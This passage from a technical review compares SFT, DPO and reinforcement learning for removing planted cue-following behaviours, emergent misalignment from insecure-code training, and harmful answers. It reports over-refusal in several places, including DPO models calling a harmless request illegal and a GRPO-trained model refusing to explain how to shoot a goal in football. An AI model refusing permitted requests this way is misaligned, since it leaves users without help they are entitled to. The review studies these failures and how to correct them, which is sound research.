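But a lack of variety can't fully explain the failure. With no mixed groups, GRPO would have left the model roughly as it was, yet accuracy without the cue fell from 47% to 25%. The runs had no KL penalty and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 50 times the one Aphale and Liu used. The reward may also have steered the model towards answers that were neither right nor the planted one, since these scored −0.2, compared with −1 for following the cue. A KL penalty or a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse, so part of this failure could be a tuning problem.

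PEARL's success on Qwen3-4B without any SFT shows that reinforcement learning could remove the behaviour. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of where the answers start, because PEARL also discarded answers that were neither right nor planted and sampled up to three times as many answers as GRPO.

### Why SFT succeeded

SFT avoids both weaknesses that held back DPO and reinforcement learning. It directly raises the probability of the right answer, even if the model never produces that answer itself, and its gradient shrinks only once the answer is likely.

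For example, suppose the planted answer has a probability near 1 and the right answer has a probability of about two in a billion. Let p be the right answer's probability and z its log-odds against the planted answer, which start at −20. SFT pushes z upwards with a strength of 1 − p, and DPO with a strength of β times the gradient weight. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the planted one, reinforcement learning pushes z upwards with an average strength of p(1−p).

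| Log-odds of the right answer | SFT | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (start) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.000000002 |
| −10 (halfway) | 1.00 | 0.00005 | 0.027 | 0.00005 |
| 0 (equally likely) | 0.50 | 0.000000002 | 0.012 | 0.25 |

Only the changes down each column matter, because a different learning rate would rescale all of it. SFT pushes at full strength for most of the way. DPO at β = 1 starts well and then weakens. Reinforcement learning hardly pushes at the start, but it would work well if another method first made the right answer common. At β = 0.1, DPO loses only about three quarters of its strength, so by this calculation it should succeed with enough updates or a high enough learning rate. It failed in the sweep at that β, which is further evidence that saturation wasn't the only cause.

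The researchers acknowledge that the multiple-choice task suited SFT particularly well. They knew exactly what they had planted, and they trained the model on prompts with the same cues and the right answers. They also concede that SFT may work partly by making a model forget what it learned before.

How completely SFT removed the behaviour is less certain than how well it ranked, because it depends on the baseline. In a control experiment, models treated with SFT chose the cued answer 26 to 34% of the time, compared with 33 to 44% for models without a planted behaviour, so removal looks complete by that measure. The report's main baselines for Qwen3-4B are lower, at 19% for the grading code and 13% for the metadata, and relative to those SFT left a good part of the behaviour in place.

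SFT doesn't always work best. *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried*, another post in the blog series on flattery, used a larger model to rewrite the sycophantic model's answers to follow seven written rules. SFT on the rewritten answers lowered sycophancy only from 46.7% to 34.8%, the worst result in the series so far, while contrastive training on the same data lowered it to 16.6%, the best. A likely reason is that a flattering answer and its rewritten version share much of their text, and SFT mostly trains the model to reproduce that text, while contrastive training isolates the difference. In a multiple-choice question, the difference is a single letter, so imitating the right one is enough.

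### When nobody knows the trigger

Developers often see a bad behaviour without knowing what triggers it, so they can't write corrections for it as the researchers in the multiple-choice study did. He et al. imitated this situation by training GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. This made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medicine to a bored user, and a judge model rated 29.5% of its answers as misaligned. Their correction data consisted of 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6.

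SFT on these answers still removed most of the misalignment, cutting the misaligned share to 3.8%. GRPO without any SFT cut it to 0.25%, so reinforcement learning did better here. The difference grew when the team tried to bring the behaviour back by training on more insecure code. After 18,000 further examples, the SFT model gave misaligned answers 14.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for a model trained with SFT and then GRPO.

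This order could be an artefact, because GRPO's reward came from the same judge that scored the final answers. But a different, larger judge model also gave a lower figure for SFT followed by GRPO (6.5%) than for SFT alone (13.3%). The task also suited GRPO, because about 70% of the planted model's answers were already acceptable and a judge that scores from 0 to 100 seldom gives every answer in a group the same reward.

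However, SFT can sometimes work without corrections that match the trigger. He et al. also took the Qwen3-4B model on which GRPO had failed and trained it with SFT on 6,000 general reasoning examples without planted cues. The share of questions on which it switched to the cued answer fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. After DPO had failed in the earlier multiple-choice experiment, ordinary SFT on new questions lowered the rate from 89% to 36%. But in the GPT-OSS-20B model that targeted SFT had already corrected, the general reasoning examples raised the rate from 5.9% to 11.1%.

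## Removing harmful answers that ordinary training leaves

A model that has learned to follow instructions will follow many dangerous ones too, even if no one planted that behaviour, and preference training is a common way to stop it. The behaviour is usually weaker than the planted ones. In two of the studies below, models trained only with SFT gave harmful answers to roughly 40 to 60% of dangerous requests, so on many prompts a small margin should be enough to make the safe answer more likely, and saturation is a less likely obstacle. But developers also have to watch for over-refusal, because a model can become safe by refusing harmless requests along with the harmful ones.

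### An answer outside the data

The dispute over whether DPO suits this task goes back to *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, in which Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led academic benchmarks when the developers of ChatGPT and Claude used PPO.

Their theoretical argument rests on a counterexample with the same set-up as Song and colleagues' example about coverage, in which the reference model gives two answers half the time each and never gives a third. Here the only preference pair prefers the first answer to the second. If the trained model gives these two with probabilities a and b, the DPO loss is

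log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss is zero whenever b is zero, even if a is small. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the unlabelled third answer 90% of the time therefore has a loss of zero. RLHF can't produce that model, because an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero.

This argument depends on the third answer starting with a probability of exactly zero, but a real language model gives every text some probability. RLHF's protection therefore depends on the reward model. Suppose the third answer starts with a probability of one in a million and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above the other two. At β = 0.1, the optimal model gives that answer about 2% of the time. If the error is 2 points, it gives that answer 99.8% of the time.

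Xu and colleagues accept that PPO can exploit such errors. They prove that every solution PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO can't reach some of DPO's solutions. DPO can therefore fail in more ways, though the proof doesn't show how often it does. In a test with 8 prompts and 8 responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect.

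The counterexample supports the structural view only while the pairs stay fixed, since freshly sampled pairs would soon include the third answer.

### Safety improved when the data changed

Xu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a public dataset with two answers to each question and separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They chose the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They graded the results with scoring models that were released with the dataset but not used in training. Helpfulness is scored relative to another model trained by the dataset's creators, so a negative score means the answers were less helpful than that model's.

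| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO from that model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO after further SFT on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO after further SFT on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| Iterated DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterated DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterated DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |

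In iterated DPO, the model with the extra SFT generated new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs. In each later round, the latest model generated the answers and also served as the reference model.

The loss was the same in every DPO run, yet safety rose from 55% to nearly 100%. By the test used for other failures, DPO's poor safety was a data problem. The later rounds are weaker evidence for this because moving the reference model also weakens the regularisation. If the rewards stay the same and training is perfect, four rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.025. The first round doesn't have this problem, and it alone raised safety by 15 points over DPO on the fixed pairs. Some of that gain may come from the reward model's labels rather than the fresh answers.

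Training on fresh answers did not make DPO more helpful. Iterated DPO's helpfulness score stayed near −3, while PPO reached 4.47 after the same SFT. This gap is the paper's best evidence on safety data that the two methods differ in more than the source of their answers. One possible reason is that PPO uses the size of the reward, while DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher, so a large gain in helpfulness counts no more in DPO than a tiny one.

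Unequal tuning could also explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues kept DPO at β = 0.1 and a learning rate of one millionth, and varied only the batch size. They trained DPO for two passes over the data and PPO for five, and used validation data to select the best saved version of the PPO model. On a different dialogue dataset, DPO scored almost the same at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, but they report no tests of other learning rates.

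### What filtering the pairs did to each method

Some SafeRLHF pairs contain two unsafe answers, and others contain two safe ones. Xu and colleagues removed the first kind, then the second, leaving only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

| Pairs used | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Without doubly unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
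| Mixed pairs only | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

Filtering alone, without new answers, raised DPO's safety by 24 points. This agrees with the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which pairs of similar answers caused the harm.

The last row also affects how to read the paper's main safety comparison, which uses DPO trained on mixed pairs and PPO trained on all pairs. In that comparison, DPO scores 95.8% for safety and −2.86 for helpfulness, against PPO's 99.5% and 1.69. When both methods used only mixed pairs, DPO was slightly safer and much more helpful than PPO. The DPO model probably started from a better point, since its unfiltered figures match the run after SFT on safe answers and PPO's match the run without it.

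PPO's helpfulness collapsed because a reward model trained only on mixed pairs learns to reward safety but not usefulness, and refusing is always safe. Xu and colleagues report that the PPO model often declined to respond at all. DPO's helpfulness also fell by more than 5 points when the doubly safe pairs were removed, so the missing information hurt both methods.

### Three changes that made PPO work

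PPO also needed adjustments to perform well. Xu and colleagues started with batches of 64 answers and added three changes in turn. They first normalised the advantages, which puts them on a common scale within each batch. They then increased the batch size, to 512 by default. Finally, they made the reference model slowly follow the model in training, so the KL penalty doesn't tie the trained model to its starting point.

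The table shows the results on dialogue and programming problems. A separate reward model scored the dialogue answers, and a programming problem counts as solved if at least one of five programs passes the tests. The dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the programming model had 34 billion.

| Training | Dialogue | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
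| PPO, small batches | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |

On dialogue, PPO scored higher than ordinary DPO's 0.611 even without the three changes, which added little. On programming, PPO without them solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model. That result alone would have suggested that PPO makes models worse. Batch size is an ordinary setting, so the part of the failure it caused was a tuning problem, but the other two changes alter the algorithm itself.

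Iterated DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO on dialogue. When GPT-4 compared PPO with iterated DPO on 100 prompts, PPO won 36, lost 28 and tied 36, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The programming results are harder to explain with the data view, because iterated DPO still fell below the SFT model even though test cases gave almost perfect labels. However, DPO's training answers were not very fresh, since the team sampled five programs per problem from the base model and used a correct solution from the dataset when all five were wrong. PPO kept sampling new programs over 16 passes. Lanchantin and colleagues later found that online DPO roughly matched GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so models can learn from this kind of feedback with the DPO loss.

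The starting model also mattered far more for DPO than for PPO. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of problems when training began from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it began after SFT. With PPO, it solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. This fits the view that DPO is fragile when its preference pairs don't resemble what the model would write.

### When DPO removes harmful answers but refuses too much

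In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) tested DPO on more models and measured over-refusal directly. They used SFT to teach eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them on about 27,000 fixed pairs from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan. SafeDPO swaps the preference when the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, discards pairs with two unsafe responses, and adds an offset to the loss.

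The table gives averages over the eight models. The harmful requests come from four benchmarks. The harmless requests come from two others and use words that make them sound dangerous. A judge model scored the quality of answers on three chat benchmarks, using a scale of 1 to 5. MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Quality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
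| SFT only | 41.8% | 3.0% | 4.05 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 28.5% | 3.69 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 5.6% | 3.98 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 19.2% | 2.70 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 5.7% | 4.16 | 57.7% |

DPO removed 85% of the harmful answers, so this experiment contradicts any general claim that DPO can't suppress an unwanted behaviour. But DPO also made the models refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests. For example, when one user asked how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, the DPO model replied that this was malicious and illegal, then repeated the refusal.

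Models trained with DPO answered fewer harmful requests than those trained with Suan in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, although the paper's abstract claims "superior safety alignment" for Suan. Suan's advantage is a better balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Its models refused about as many harmless requests as IPO's but answered fewer than half as many harmful ones. SafeDPO's low figure for harmful answers is weaker evidence of safety, because its models often gave poor answers whether or not the request was harmful.

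### How Suan changes the loss

Suan has two parts. The first replaces DPO's margin with the gap between the two responses' current log-probabilities:

preference loss = −log σ( gap + τ ), with τ = 1

DPO gives every pair the same weight at first, even if the model already strongly prefers the chosen response. Suan's weight is less than one in a billion for a pair with a gap of +20, where the model already favours the chosen response. At a gap of −20, where the model favours the rejected response, the weight is almost 1 and stays high until the gap has nearly closed. Training with Suan should therefore change good behaviour very little while continuing to correct bad habits.

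The second part pulls the probability of each response back towards its value under the reference model:

penalty = β · log cosh( ½ · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ), added up over the two responses

This pull has a strength of at most β/2. It opposes likelihood displacement by pushing the chosen response's probability back up if it falls below the reference value.

In the worked example of a strong habit, the correct answer starts with a probability of about two in a billion, and the model can give only one other answer. The two parts balance when that probability reaches about 89% at β = 0.1, or 99% at β = 0.01. Suan would reverse the habit at either value, but at β = 0.1 the model would still give the bad answer about one time in nine.

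The gap has the drawback of favouring short texts. If the chosen response is a one-line refusal and the rejected one is a page of dangerous instructions, the gap may be positive even for a model that usually complies. Suan would then learn almost nothing from the pair. This could explain part of its lower refusal rate and some of the remaining harmful answers.

Cherednichenko and Klypa suggest that likelihood displacement contributes to DPO's over-refusal. They show that the chosen responses became much less likely during DPO training of Gemma 2, but not during Suan training. However, Gemma 2 also had the lowest refusal rate of the eight DPO models on both benchmarks of harmless requests. Displacement may still contribute to over-refusal, but one model's training curve isn't enough to establish that it does.

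The data are another possible explanation. Xu and colleagues found that training on safety pairs alone made even PPO models refuse too often. PKU-SafeRLHF was built to teach safety, and adding pairs that reject needless refusals might have corrected the DPO models without a new loss. Suan's success on the same pairs shows that the loss also matters, but not that a new loss is necessary.

The tuning was uneven as well. The baselines used the default settings from their own papers, while Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's τ and β using Llama 3.1 and benchmarks that also appear in the final results. This alone can't explain the gap in refusals, since varying τ changed the refusal rate by only about 2 points. They also varied β for DPO on Llama 3.1. The quality of DPO's answers collapsed at β = 0.01, and Suan produced fewer refusals and better answers than DPO at every value they compared.

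However, all the methods used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 200 times the default in the original DPO paper. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the team trained only adapters (small weight matrices added to the frozen model), which usually need a higher rate than full training. Still, a lower rate or stopping training earlier might have given DPO a balance closer to Suan's. The experiment also didn't include reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether PPO or GRPO would have done better on the same prompts.

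### A comparison with reinforcement learning

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) compares DPO with reinforcement learning and measures over-refusal. Its method, TARS, trains a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason about a request before answering. Training starts with light SFT on about 3,600 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, followed by GRPO on 2,000 prompts. During GRPO, a moderation service scores the safety of answers to harmful prompts, and a reward model scores the quality of answers to harmless ones.

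The SFT and DPO baselines started from the same lightly trained model and used the same prompts and a matching amount of compute, but learned from saved responses instead of fresh ones. For DPO, the team ranked eight responses to each prompt with the same rewards as TARS and formed four pairs. The team trained every method on five mixtures, in which 10 to 90% of the prompts were harmful. They measured safety by attacking each model with four techniques for getting round its refusals, and measured over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

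TARS had the best balance of safety and compliance. Training on a larger share of harmful prompts made the reinforcement learning models safer but also more likely to refuse. The same change barely affected the SFT and DPO models, which also did worse than TARS on tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge.

DPO had surprisingly little effect on safety here, given that it removed 85% of harmful answers in the Suan experiment. The tests differ, since TARS faced deliberate attacks, but the learning rate for DPO was also suspiciously high. Kim and colleagues trained the DPO baseline at 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the rate they used for reinforcement learning and 600 times the 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Interconnects gave for DPO.

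Adapters could make a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ reasonable, but the baseline's training details don't mention any. In discussing TARS, the paper says that training updates all of the model's parameters. If the same was true of the DPO baseline, its learning rate was extremely high. Even if the team used adapters, and these allowed a rate ten times higher than full training, the baseline's rate would be equivalent to a full-training rate 30 times the original DPO default.

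The baseline also used β = 0.01, the value at which DPO's answers collapsed in the Suan experiment. The paper says that trying other configurations didn't solve the problems with SFT and DPO, but all the extra configurations it reports are for SFT, so nothing in it shows that the team tuned DPO. They did test several versions of TARS, varying the amount of initial SFT, the mixture of prompts and the rewards.

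The baseline may have been trained mainly by SFT rather than DPO. It used RPO, a variant of DPO that adds an SFT term for the chosen response, here with a weight of 3. At the start of training, the DPO part of the loss pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a strength of 0.5β, or 0.005. The SFT term's push is equally strong if it averages the loss over the tokens of a 600-token response, but 600 times as strong if it sums the loss over all tokens. Summing would make the baseline almost pure SFT, which would explain why it behaved so much like the SFT model.

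The comparison therefore shows that the full TARS recipe worked better than one poorly documented DPO run. It can't separate the effects of fresh answers, the loss and the learning rate. A DPO run at a conventional learning rate, without the SFT term, would be a simple next test.

### Inside the trained models

A model that stops giving harmful answers may have lost the ability to give them, or may only have learned to avoid them. Kim and colleagues compared how the last layer of their models represented attack prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When they projected these representations onto a plane, the two kinds of prompt were more widely separated under TARS than under SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning.

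They take this as a sign that TARS distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts better. But the attack prompts contained strings that an algorithm had optimised separately against each model, so the separation may partly reflect the odd text. The projection method, UMAP, also doesn't preserve distances reliably. Even a real difference would concern how models recognise a prompt, not whether reinforcement learning removes the ability to answer harmful requests more thoroughly than DPO does.

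### Reinforcement learning that learned to refuse everything

TARS worked only after the team had dealt with two failures. One came from the initial SFT. Using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and six passes over the data, instead of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and three, made the model's answers less varied. Reinforcement learning then produced a narrower range of trade-offs between safety and refusal. This was a tuning problem in the stage before reinforcement learning. The loss of variety resembles what Aphale and Liu observed in coding models.

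The other failure appeared when the team trained with GRPO on harmful prompts alone. The reward soon reached its maximum, the answers got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions might be risky and refused to give any. When the SFT data included examples with empty reasoning, the model learned to refuse without reasoning.

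Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for answering them well, fixed the needless refusals. The algorithm stayed the same, so the fault lay in the prompts and rewards. Training on freshly generated answers had not prevented the problem, because the safety reward gave needless refusals the maximum score.
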